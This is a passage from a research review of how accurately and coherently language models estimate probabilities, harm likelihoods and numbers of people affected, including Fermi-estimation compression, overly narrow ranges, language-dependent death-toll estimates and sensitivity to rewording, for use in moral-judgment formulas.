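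Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 give coherent probabilities. They asked the models to judge the likelihood of events in 24 pairs, such as a random day in England in 2025 being rainy and being cold, and combined the answers into eight sums that should each equal zero. No model was fully coherent, though the larger models' sums were closer to zero. The sums deviated from zero in much the same pattern as those calculated from people's judgments.

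One explanation that Zhu and Griffiths favour comes from a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. In this theory, a person draws a few cases from memory or imagination, counts how often the event happens in them, and then pulls the result towards 50%. The average answer is:

answer = (N·θ + β) / (N + 2β)

Here θ is the underlying probability, N is the number of cases, and β is the strength of the pull. With N = 8 and β = 1, the answer is 0.8θ + 0.1. If the underlying probability of A is 40%, the answer is 42%. If that 40% consists of a 30% chance of A with B and a 10% chance of A without B, the answers for those are 34% and 18%. They add up to 52%, ten points more than the answer for A alone.

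This problem doesn't break the first rule, because the 40% becomes 42% and the remaining 60% becomes 58%, which still add up to 100%. A model can therefore pass the simplest coherence test while overestimating every small probability and underestimating every large one. Zhu and Griffiths's data don't establish that models work this way, since a rival theory based on random noise predicts the same pattern.

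The best models of 2026 are much more coherent. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on a version of the second rule:

P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X | z)

The sum runs over the possible states z of something the model has to infer, such as whether a newspaper is careful or careless. In one item, newspapers with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. The correct chance that one of these newspapers is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if that newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, so the overall chance of closing is 30.7%. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate prompt and compared the model's direct answer for the overall chance with the one implied by its other answers.

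The two differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The gaps for Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were larger, typically equivalent to 7 to 9 points for a probability near 50%, and persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Most of this incoherence was specific to individual items, like the item-level error in answers to Fermi questions.

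Even the most coherent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, gave direct answers that were about four times as far from the truth as from its own implied answers, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). Part of this error came from items that, like vignettes, gave the evidence in words such as "usually", so the model couldn't know which number Potash had used to generate the item.

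Researchers can still use a coherence check to spot bad answers without knowing the true value. In Potash's data, answers with large gaps had two to five times the error of coherent ones. But breaking the question into parts did not reliably improve the estimate. The answer implied by the parts was closer to the truth than the direct one in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) used 60 short scenarios that are more like moral vignettes, such as someone taking an exam. They asked 16 models for the chance of success and the chance of failure in separate prompts. The scenarios gave no probabilities and had no recorded outcomes. On average, the two answers added up to 110% for GPT-5.4, 104% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 95% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a scenario did state the probability, every model repeated it and the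 bias disappeared.

The total alone can't show whether a model's estimates are optimistic or pessimistic, because a model that gives success 70% and failure 40% has the same total, 110%, as one that gives success 40% and failure 70%. Cho and Koshiyama nevertheless interpret totals above 100% as optimism and totals below it as pessimism. A safer reading is that GPT-5.4 tends to give too high a chance to whichever outcome the question mentions. If this also holds for harms, asking for the chance of an injury will produce a figure about ten points higher than asking for the chance of no injury and subtracting it from 100%.

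Asking about each possible outcome separately can produce inconsistent probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested a specialised decision model called Jev and the general-purpose Qwen3.8-27B by asking separately whether each of three mutually exclusive labels applied. Jev's probabilities added up to 114% on average and Qwen's to 71%. Rescaling them to 100% didn't make them match the probabilities that the same models gave when choosing among all three labels at once. A researcher who wants the chances of no injury, a minor injury and a serious injury may therefore get different numbers from three separate questions than from one.

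### Likelihoods compared with people's

A coherent set of likelihoods can still differ from what people believe. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, using human and model ratings, from 0 to 100, of how likely 210 everyday consequences are. One item is that crops perished after a drought, and another is that the water became contaminated. Between 25 and 30 people rated each item, and eight models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each one 30 times.

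The models agreed with people about outcomes that people found very likely or very unlikely. They agreed much less about outcomes in between, partly because they rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale. This is the opposite of the pull towards 50% in the Bayesian Sampler. In a follow-up on 30 items, giving the models more room to reason did not significantly change their median ratings.

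People also disagreed with each other most about the middling items, but the human averages for those items were not mostly noise. When Kamath and colleagues had a new group of people rate 30 of the items, the new averages had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the old ones.

The result is a concern for moral vignettes, even though the items are not moral cases, because the judgment in a vignette often depends on a harm that may or may not happen. If people put the chance of that harm at 50% and the model's estimate is 20%, a formula that multiplies likelihood by harm will give less than half the expected harm that people have in mind.

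### Words for probabilities

Some systems, such as SafetyAnalyst, prompt the model for a word instead of a number. Models interpret such words roughly as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to turn 11 expressions into numbers from 0 to 100. The models' averages followed the same order as people's but were mostly somewhat higher. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. A researcher who codes a model's "possible" as 37% would therefore record a likelihood about 14 points below the models' average. The human average also doesn't represent people's answers very well, since they tend to put "possible" either near 0 or near 50.

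Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested the reverse step, from numbers to words. They simulated the output of a prediction program by drawing 100 probabilities at a time from each of 100 distributions. The distributions combined ten peaks, from 5% to 95%, with ten degrees of concentration around the peak. They gave each list to nine models, which picked one of seven labels for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". The uncertainty label should depend on how tightly the probabilities cluster.

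Each prompt placed the numbers in one of six contexts: floods, cancer, severe drug allergy, gambling, restaurant recommendations, and hikes to see the northern lights. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues ran every case ten times at each of ten temperature settings.

| Model | Likelihood score | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.11 |
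| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 |

These scores, which Cerda-Mardini and colleagues call calibration scores, measure whether a model uses stronger words for higher probabilities. This is different from calibration in the forecasting sense. To calculate a score, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues take all pairs of cases with different labels and find the share in which the stronger label went with the higher number, counting ties as half. They then multiply this share by log(k)/log(7), where k is the number of labels the model used, to penalise models that use few labels.

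A model could get a perfect score with badly misplaced labels. If it called 35% "about as likely as not", 45% "likely", 55% "very likely" and everything higher "virtually certain", and used the three weaker labels in order for lower probabilities, its labels would still follow the order of the numbers. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues therefore also compared the labels with probability ranges set by experts. GPT-5.4's labels were off by an average of 8 percentage points, while most of the other models were off by 24 to 41. GPT-5.4 also gave the same label every time it saw the same case.

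The low uncertainty scores may partly reflect how few labels the models used. A model that uses only two of the seven labels can't score above 0.36, even if it always uses them in the right order, and all nine models mostly used a few moderate labels such as "somewhat certain". The scores also depend on how uncertainty is defined. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used the variance of each distribution instead of its concentration, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57, which is still far below its score for likelihood.

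When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues supplied the peak and the concentration directly, so that the models didn't have to work them out from a hundred raw numbers, no model's scores improved. GPT-5.4 performed exactly as before, and several smaller models did slightly worse. The weaker models therefore seem to have trouble choosing the word rather than summarising the numbers. This is a reason to ask them for a number instead when the estimate will go into a moral formula, although the test can't show whether that number would be accurate.

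### Small probabilities

Suppose the true chance of a harm is 0.1% and a model estimates 1%. The estimate is off by only 0.9 percentage points, but it is ten times too high. Multiplying the chance by the size of the harm carries the whole tenfold error into the result, so the expected loss from a $1 million harm comes out as $10,000 instead of $1,000.

The usual tests of probability estimates are poor at detecting when a model confuses a 1% chance with a 0.1% chance. Many forecasting scores use the squared error, and this mistake adds only about 0.00008 to the expected penalty. Answering 50% when the true chance is 60% adds 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. Checking calibration directly also requires a great many events. Even if the true chance is 1%, there is a 37% probability that none of 100 such events will happen, so 100 forecasts with known outcomes can't reliably distinguish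 a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance.

Coherence tests can also miss large relative errors in small probabilities. In the Bayesian Sampler formula, a much weaker pull towards 50%, with N = 98 and β = 1, gives an answer of 0.98θ + 0.01. This would break the second coherence rule by only one percentage point, less than the average gap Potash found for the best models. Yet it would turn a true 0.1% into 1.1%, eleven times the true value. It is unclear whether current models make such errors, because most recent tests avoid small probabilities. Potash kept the target probabilities between 10% and 90%, Cho and Koshiyama chose scenarios with reasonable answers between 20% and 80%, and the lowest peak in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* was 5%.

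The answer format alone can introduce error. Cho and Koshiyama, and Petridis and colleagues, asked for whole numbers from 0 to 100. On that scale, a model that estimates a risk at 0.1% has to answer either 0, which removes the harm from the formula, or 1, which makes it ten times as likely as the model estimated. Asking for the number of cases in a million would avoid this problem, though the model might still guess badly.

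Estimates given in words are even less reliable. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists average human interpretations of 14% for "very low chance" and 29% for "small chance". In the studies pooled by *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, people interpreted "rare" as about 10%. *Words or numbers?*, a review of research on medicine leaflets, found that people estimated the risk of rare side effects about ten percentage points higher when leaflets used words instead of numbers. If the actual risk is 0.1%, ten extra points make it look about a hundred times larger. So a researcher who converts "rare" into the average human interpretation may predict people's judgments well but get the actual risk very wrong.

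### When the harm is worse

People's estimates of how likely an outcome is can depend on how harmful it is, but a formula that multiplies likelihood by harm assumes that the two estimates are separate. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* describes an experiment in which participants saw a grid where some cells stood for bad apples and estimated the chance of picking one at random. They gave a higher chance when the bad apples were fatally poisonous than when they were merely sour. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews earlier studies which found that people also take the same verbal expression of likelihood to mean a higher probability when the outcome is more severe, even when both outcomes are equally common.

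Severity can also affect how professionals rate likelihood, though results vary by country. In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) gave weather professionals in Southeast Asia the numerical chance of an impact and asked them to choose a warning category for its likelihood. In the main study, professionals in Indonesia and Vietnam chose higher categories for severe impacts than for minor ones with the same stated chance, but those in Malaysia and the Philippines showed no reliable difference. An earlier pilot had found the effect in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. In all four countries, however, forecasters who rated an impact as more severe also tended to rate it as more likely.

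Liefgreen and colleagues suggest that forecasters are guarding against the more harmful mistake. Underestimating the chance of a deadly flood is usually worse than overestimating it, so a forecaster has a reason to err on the high side. This may be sensible in a warning, but a formula that already accounts for severity would then count it twice. Suppose a cannonball has a 20% chance of splashing either a blank sheet of paper or a finished painting, and that ruining the painting is ten times as bad. The expected harm should be ten times as great for the painting. If the estimated chance of a splash rises to 30% just because the object is a painting, the expected harm becomes 15 times as great.

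There is little evidence on whether language models do this. The contexts in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* ranged from restaurant tips to cancer, and Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that higher stakes had no systematic effect on the calibration scores. But they calculated those scores within each context from the order of the labels, so a model that used somewhat stronger words for every cancer case could keep the same order and score. The result for GPT-5.4 is more reassuring, because its labels closely followed the numbers and context made little difference. However, those prompts supplied the probabilities, which a model usually has to estimate in a moral vignette.

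Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, which found that models were less likely to explain a medical probability when the scenario was more severe. If models also decline to estimate the chance of severe harms, a formula could lack those estimates in the cases that matter most.

A better test would change only what gets wet, keep everything that affects the chance of the splash the same, and ask for that chance in a separate prompt each time. If a model gave a higher estimate for the painting, that would be an error, though people sometimes make it too.

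## Estimates of how many people are affected

Some combination rules also need the number of people affected. A vignette may state the number, as in "5 people were injured". It may mention people separately, such as the child who cannonballs into the pool and the children in the art tent, and leave the model to count them. Or it may only describe a situation, such as a factory that has contaminated a town's well, and the model must infer the number from general knowledge about towns and wells.

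Even when a text includes a number, the victim count can be vague or implicit. *Extracting Victim Counts from Text* (2023) gives the examples of "dozens of people", which is a range, and "one logger", which only implies a single victim. Counting the people a text mentions is harder, because a model can leave some out, as InstructGPT often did.

Sometimes the text does not contain the relevant number. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compares a language model's disaster reports, written from a stream of messages, with official reports for the same days. For Cyclone Idai and Hurricanes Irma and Maria, 85% to 90% of the figures in the model's reports matched a number in the messages, and a manual check found that 24 of 25 such matches were genuine. Only 14% to 20% of the official figures matched a number in the messages, and 21 of the 25 matches checked were coincidences.

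### Who counts as affected

Suppose every fact about the contaminated well is known. The question "How many people are affected?" still has several correct answers (the numbers are invented):

| Who counts | Number |
|---|---|
| People who became ill | 600 |
| People who became ill, plus their close relatives | 2,400 |
| People who drank the water | 6,000 |
| Taxpayers who pay for a new well | 12,000 |

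The highest answer is 20 times the lowest, a difference of 1.3 orders of magnitude even without any estimation error. If a model counts the taxpayers and the human raters count the patients, their answers will differ widely although neither is wrong.

The count also has to cover only the people who suffer the harm in question. A formula that multiplies the harm of a week's illness by 12,000 taxpayers gives a meaningless total, because most of them lose only a little money. It is safer to name each group in the question, ask for its size, and multiply that number by the harm to that group.

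Compilers of official records have to make the same choices. The disaster database EM-DAT, which *Climate-Related Disasters and the Death Toll* (2021) uses, records deaths and people affected as separate numbers, and either 10 deaths or 100 people affected is enough for a disaster to be included. Records also differ in which deaths they attribute to a disaster. *Assessing On-the-Ground Disaster Impact Using Online Data Sources* (2025), which tests language models on news articles and Reddit posts, notes that both sources reported deaths and injuries in Orange County, Florida, during Hurricane Irma, while the official loss database, which counts only direct damage, shows none. A model that read the news correctly would therefore be wrong when judged against that database.

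### Breaking a number into factors

If the vignette gives no number, the usual method is Fermi estimation, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. It breaks an unknown quantity into factors that are easier to guess and multiplies them. For the well, the guesses might be:

1. The town has 20,000 residents.
2. The well supplies 40% of them, or 8,000 people.
3. Of those, 75% drink the tap water, which leaves 6,000.
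4. One in ten drinkers becomes ill, which gives 600 patients.

The errors in the factors multiply too. If all four guesses are twice the true value, the estimated number of patients is 16 times the true number. If each guess is off by a factor of two in a random direction, some of the errors cancel and the typical error is about a factor of four. (A factor of two is 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, and four independent errors of that size combine to 0.3 × √4 = 0.6.) Fermi estimation therefore works well when the errors are unrelated, but badly when they are all in the same direction or when the estimator forgets a factor.

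### What 2.51 million answers show

Fortuna and Bertalanič, whose error formula separates overall bias, item-level error and sampling noise, tested Fermi estimation in 15 openly available models with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from realFP, a set of real-world Fermi problems. Each model answered most questions about 350 times.

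An answer counted as having the right order of magnitude if it was within a factor of about three of the true value. Depending on the model, 12% to 34% of answers met this standard, and 30% to 63% were off by a factor of more than 100. The table gives the results for five of the models.

| Model | Right order of magnitude | More than 100 times off | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 34% | 31% | 9 times |
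| Qwen2.5 72B | 28% | 34% | 12 times |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27% | 36% | 15 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 40% | 25 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 63% | about 760 times |

Asking again hardly helped, because most of the error was item-level. If the item-level share of the variance is ρ (0.906 in the median model), the number of independent answers that N repeated answers are worth is:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

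With N = 30 and ρ = 0.906, this is 30 / 27.3, or 1.1, so thirty answers are barely more informative than one. Fortuna and Bertalanič also found little benefit from averaging real answers on the logarithmic scale. A team of thirty copies of a model had a median of 1.7% less error than a single copy, and at most 5.4% less. If the answers to each question had scattered around the truth, averaging would have removed 74% to 79% of the error. Raising the temperature made four of the models' answers more varied but changed the error of the averages by only about 1%.

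Discussion brought the copies' answers closer together without making them much more accurate. In teams of five, each copy received the others' answers and revised its own, twice. The spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, and for 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies gave the same number on at least half of the questions. The item-level error stayed at about 2.6 orders of magnitude. Copies that received only their own earlier answer improved at least as much as copies that received the others' answers. A software fault had garbled some of the answers shown to other copies, but leaving out the affected teams gave nearly the same result. If five copies settle on 60,000 drinkers, their agreement is therefore not evidence that the number is right.

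A mixture of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than those models had in teams of their own copies, but it did not clearly beat the best of the five. None of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič scored was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. The models tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction, perhaps because they had learned from similar text. Errors in the answer key could also produce this pattern, but an audit flagged only 5.5% of the questions, too few to explain most of it.

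Breaking a question into factors had mixed results. Six models answered under two prompts, one that asked for an estimate with reasoning and one that explained how to multiply a chain of factors. The average error was about 2.5 orders of magnitude with the first prompt and 0.20 lower with the second. In a separate test, a group of five models listed the factors and a calculator multiplied them, which raised the share of answers more than 100 times off from 52% to 67%. Fortuna and Bertalanič attribute this to the models choosing the wrong factors, since a product of several bad guesses can be further from the truth than one bad guess at the total. The arithmetic seems right to me, because nothing stops the product from becoming absurdly large.

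### The pull towards a million

All 15 models showed compression, meaning they overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. On average, every model's estimates were too high for quantities below a million and too low for those above a billion. Fortuna and Bertalanič described each model's error with a straight line. The slopes ranged from −0.21 to −0.48, and the median model's line crossed zero error at 10^6.3, or about two million.

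With an illustrative slope of −0.3, which is milder than the median of −0.37, the expected error is:

e = −0.3 × (log₁₀ y − 6.3)

Here y is the true number and e is the error in orders of magnitude. If the true number is 1,000, log₁₀ y is 3, so e is 0.99 and the estimate is about ten times too high.

| True number | Typical estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9,800 | 10 times too high |
| 100,000 | 245,000 | 2.5 times too high |
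| 2 million | 2 million | none |
| 1 billion | 155 million | 6 times too low |

Compression can reverse a comparison between two acts. Suppose one act costs 1,000 people $5,000 each, and another costs 100,000 people $100 each. The true losses are $5 million and $10 million, so the second act does twice as much damage. With the estimates in the table, the losses are about $49 million and $25 million, so the first act looks twice as bad. This error is in the estimated number of people, and is separate from any tendency to give similar harm ratings to very different numbers of victims.

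Stretching the estimates away from two million wouldn't correct them. When Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a line to predict the true value from a model's estimate, its slope was below one, so the best correction pulled the estimates even closer together. An extreme estimate is often extreme because of item-level error. If a model estimates that ten people drank from a town's well, the most likely explanation is that the estimate is too low. The compression trend explained a median of only 17% of the item-level error variance, so an individual estimate can easily be wrong in the direction opposite to the trend.

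The compression was weaker on 500 problems from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, where the slope was −0.06 for gpt-oss-20b and almost exactly zero for Qwen3.6 27B. Many of the realFP questions are also unlike head counts, with answers that range from 10^−29 to 10^90. The questions most similar to counting people in a room were 15 about objects in containers, with true values from 13 to 382. All 14 models that answered these overestimated on average, but 15 questions are too few to establish how large the error is for small groups.

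### Newer and larger models

These models were fairly small, and Fortuna and Bertalanič had switched off the "thinking" modes that let a model reason at length before it answers. Their main prompts also asked for the final number before the reasoning, so a model that followed the format could not work through the factors in writing first. Frontier models that reason before answering could do considerably better.

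Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026), a working page for a new estimation benchmark, provides one rough comparison on nearly the same questions. It reports an unnamed frontier model's results on all 557 realFP questions. An exact answer scores 1, and each order of magnitude of error lowers the score by a third of a point. The model's median score was 0.737, an error of about a factor of six, compared with a factor of nine for gpt-oss-20b. Its average score was 0.606, while a constant guess averaged 0.22 in 2021.

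This improvement is smaller than one might expect, perhaps partly because of errors in the answer key. Sentinel warns that some recorded answers are wrong and that the model was right in some cases where it scored badly. The average score was highest for true values between 1 and 1,000 (0.671) and fell to 0.530 above a billion, which is mildly encouraging for estimates of how many people are affected. These scores ignore the direction of the error, so they can't show whether the frontier model compresses its estimates.

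Frontier models do better on some of the factors that go into a count. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models for 400 statistics about groups of people, such as the percentage of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. At the highest reasoning setting, the median error was 21% of the true value for Gemini 3 Pro, 23% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 37% for GPT-5.2. The much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had a median error of 91%. Percentages and averages have a narrower range than head counts, so the larger models' errors on whole counts could be larger.

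The models tended to underestimate percentages from a US health survey. Their median answer was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. A researcher who used such an estimate to work out how many residents have a condition that makes the contaminated water dangerous would probably get too low a number. On the Fermi questions, the models instead overestimated small counts, so no single correction would suit both kinds of question.

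More reasoning did not reliably improve the estimates. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% at the lowest reasoning setting to 37% at the highest, but there was no significant trend across all the reasoning models. In a small additional test, access to web search made the estimates worse overall. Hobor and colleagues chose statistics that don't appear word for word in published sources, so a search could easily turn up a similar figure for the wrong group. Searching should be more useful for published figures.

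*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) compares models' estimates with estimates calculated from small samples of real data. For health statistics, OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than estimates based on data from five randomly chosen people 74% of the time, and closer than those based on thirty people 38% of the time. For pay statistics, estimates from five real job listings were usually closer than the model's. Across the models and subjects, Renda and colleagues found that a model's estimate was worth about five real observations. A researcher who can check even a few dozen real cases will often get a better number from them than from the model.

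### Ranges that are too narrow

A model can give a range instead of a single number, such as 2,000 to 10,000 drinkers. The width of the range should show how far off the count could be. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested whether models' ranges are wide enough, using FermiEval, a benchmark built from Science Olympiad questions. They asked small commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, for ranges that should contain the true answer 99% of the time. The ranges contained it about 65% of the time.

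Asking for more certainty made little difference. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the truth 63% of the time when the target was 90%, 59% when it was 95%, and 64% when it was 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model considers only part of the range of possibilities it could infer and ignores the tails. If that part holds about 65% of the probability, the model's ranges can't contain the truth much more than 65% of the time, even when the target is 99%. This hypothesis fits the plateau, but they did not test it by looking inside a model.

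They corrected the ranges with a method called conformal calibration, which works as follows:

1. Collect ranges from the model for a set of questions with known answers.
2. For each question, measure how far the true answer lies outside the range, with a negative distance if it lies inside.
3. Sort the distances and find the one that is large enough to cover 99% of the questions. With 500 questions, this is the 496th smallest.
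4. Widen both ends of every new range by that distance.

After this correction, the ranges contained the true value about 99% of the time, but they were wider. Suppose a model gives a range of 1,000 to 10,000 drinkers and the distance from step 3 is two orders of magnitude. The corrected range runs from 10 to one million, which reflects the uncertainty but is of little use to a combination rule. The correction also doesn't move the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale, so it doesn't improve the best single estimate. It is reliable only for new questions that resemble the ones in step 1, so a researcher can't use physics puzzles to calibrate ranges for moral vignettes.

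Larger models also give ranges that are too narrow. In tests by Hobor and colleagues, ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the reasoning setting. The figure was about 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 20% for GPT-5.2. Conformal calibration brought most models close to 95%, but only by making the ranges several times wider.

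### Death tolls checked against records

Real events allow a more direct test of head counts. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in each of 100 airstrikes, half of them Israeli strikes on Palestinians and half Turkish strikes on Kurds. They took the date and place of each strike from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's database and asked each question 50 times in each side's language.

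GPT-3.5 gave lower death tolls in the attacker's language, by 34% in Hebrew compared with Arabic and by 33% in Turkish compared with Kurdish. In Hebrew and Turkish, it was also more likely to deny that the strike had happened or to describe a different event. Several Turkish answers about Turkish airstrikes instead described 13 Turkish captives whom Kurdish militants had killed in a cave. Counting such answers as zero deaths would widen the gap to more than 50%.

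Steinert and Kazenwadel checked the strikes they could find in Arabic news reports. The reported deaths matched the database, but GPT-3.5's estimates were significantly higher in both Arabic and Hebrew. The researchers suspect that the model confused individual strikes with deadlier, better-known ones or with the total for a whole campaign. A small rerun with GPT-4 showed the same difference between languages, though both models are now old.

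The records themselves are uncertain. According to *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024), the Uppsala database gives a low, a best and a high estimate for each event, but for 76% of its 293,658 events all three are the same because only one trusted estimate exists. Identical estimates therefore don't mean the count is exact. When it is unclear whether one person died or was only injured or captured, the database records a best estimate of zero and a high estimate of one. For an event that small, a model's estimate could differ from the record even if the model interpreted the evidence perfectly.

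An invented vignette has no recorded death toll, but a model may still base its estimate on a real event. If a vignette about a contaminated well resembles a famous case of poisoned water, the model may give a number closer to the toll in that case than to what the vignette describes. A simple test is to change the town's name and population and check whether the estimate changes accordingly.

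## Rewording, repeated sampling and changes of scale

An input estimate should stay the same when only the wording of a vignette changes, and it should change when the facts do. Checking this takes two tests. A rewording test keeps the facts and changes the words. A changed-facts test alters one fact, preferably in a way that makes the right answer easy to work out. Here are some invented estimates of the cost of replacing the neighbour's windows:

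| Version of the vignette | Correct change | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hank breaks all ten windows | | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Hank smashes every one of the ten windows | none | $2,000 | $3,500 |
| The house has twenty windows and Hank breaks them all | doubles | $2,000 | $4,000 |

Model P passes the rewording test perfectly, but so would a program that always answers $2,000. It fails the changed-facts test, because twice as many windows should cost about twice as much. Model Q passes that test, but a change of verb raises its estimate by 75%. In orders of magnitude, the size of either failure is:

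error = log₁₀(new estimate / old estimate) − log₁₀(correct ratio)

Model Q's error on the rewording is 0.24, and Model P's error on the twenty windows is −0.3.

When a harm has no price, a researcher who edits a scenario often knows only whether the estimate should rise or fall. A child should presumably be more upset about a ruined painting than about a wet sheet of blank paper, but nobody can say by how many points. An edit meant to change one estimate should also leave the others unchanged. Swapping plain windows for stained glass should raise the estimated cost but not the estimated number of people who live in the house.

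### Different words, same facts

Most published rewording tests measure models' verdicts rather than their estimates of harm, likelihood or numbers affected. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models to agree or disagree with proposals about 14 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a repairman who can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability has the chance to rob a store. In some versions of the prompt, the proposal was that he should rob it, and in others that he should not. Each model answered each version 30 times.

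A model that agrees with one proposal should disagree with the other, so the two rates of agreement should add up to about 100%, much as the chances of a harm and of no harm should. (Someone who thinks the robbery is allowed but not required could reject both, but human coders found that kind of view in only one of 198 responses.) The totals follow from the published averages:

| Models | Agree with "should" | Agree with "should not" | Total |
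|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 116% |

The small models mostly disagreed with whatever the prompt proposed. The US models look nearly coherent, but their total is an average over very different dilemmas. In the robbery case, the US models agreed 40% of the time that the man should rob the store and only 2% of the time that he should not.

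These models probably do not object to a man not robbing a store. Some seem to have answered "disagree" because they disagreed with the robbery. The prompt contained only the proposal, with no question or explanation of what "agree" meant, and the models had to give their decision before their reasoning. Human coders read 102 responses that had been counted as support for an action and found that 39 did not support it. In 25 of those 39, the reasoning opposed the action. According to the human coding, support was 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not", a much smaller shift than in the raw answers.

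This makes the study weaker evidence that models' moral views are unstable, but it is a serious warning for anyone who collects input estimates. A program that extracts a single label from each reply would record the wrong answer and discard the reasoning that contradicts it.

Elkins and Chun also collected scores from 0 to 100 for the good and bad consequences of each action, using the same instructions for every wording. They didn't analyse these scores, although they are much closer to input estimates than the verdicts are.

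Irrelevant text can shift verdicts too. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put a short story before each moral question, about something like a pleasant picnic, an ordinary morning or a foul smell. After an unpleasant story, Llama 3.2 3B became over 30 percentage points less likely to choose the moral action in clear-cut cases. But pleasant and neutral stories also made this model choose the moral action less often, and across the four models the gap between unpleasant and neutral stories was at most a little over ten points. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from the extra text rather than its mood. The stories were far longer than some of the questions, averaging 941 characters compared with 57 for the everyday situations in one question set. For GPT-4.1, most of the effects were not statistically significant.

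Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, changed a few words in statements such as "completely cutting my teenage daughter from the internet" so that they began "Feeling relief" or "Feeling sadness", and asked seven models to rate the conduct from 1 to 7. Qwen3 8B's ratings rose by an average of 1.21 points with a positive emotion and fell by 1.15 with a negative one. The shifts were much smaller for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and human raters showed no systematic shift.

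An emotion can be relevant because it can reveal something about a person's motives. The exceptions in the data fit this reading, since remorse raised the models' ratings despite being a negative emotion, and relief lowered them despite being a positive one. The models may have treated remorse as a sign of good character and relief as a sign of bad character. If so, their answers were not random, although they inferred more from the emotion than people did.

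A second test by Saim and Jiang found a more serious problem. They used groups of nearly identical claims, for example that a woman can expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, or because she cheated on him. They added the same emotions to every claim in a group. In up to 20% of cases, the unreasonable claims then received higher ratings than the reasonable ones. This would not happen if an emotion changed every rating by the same amount, so its effect depends on the claim.

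Translation is a more drastic rewording. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) reports that switching the language of either the story or the model's reasoning between English and Chinese, while keeping the other fixed, reversed 8% to 32% of verdicts, depending on the model and dataset. By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) reports that prompt language explained less than 0.2% of the variance in acceptability ratings across nine languages.

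These results are compatible because a change of language can make some verdicts harsher and others milder, which flips many individual verdicts but barely moves the average. Some of the flips may also be ordinary variation between runs. A researcher who compares only average ratings would miss the flips, which matter because a combination rule needs an estimate for each vignette.

The more capable models were usually steadier, but not always. In the negation study, Grok 4.1's apparent support for an action varied between wordings by 0.47 without reasoning and by 0.20 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. But Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, varied by 0.71, which was more than one of the small open models did. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), a study of consumer choices, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 was about three times as sensitive to a cue about pleasure or usefulness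 as the 4-billion version.

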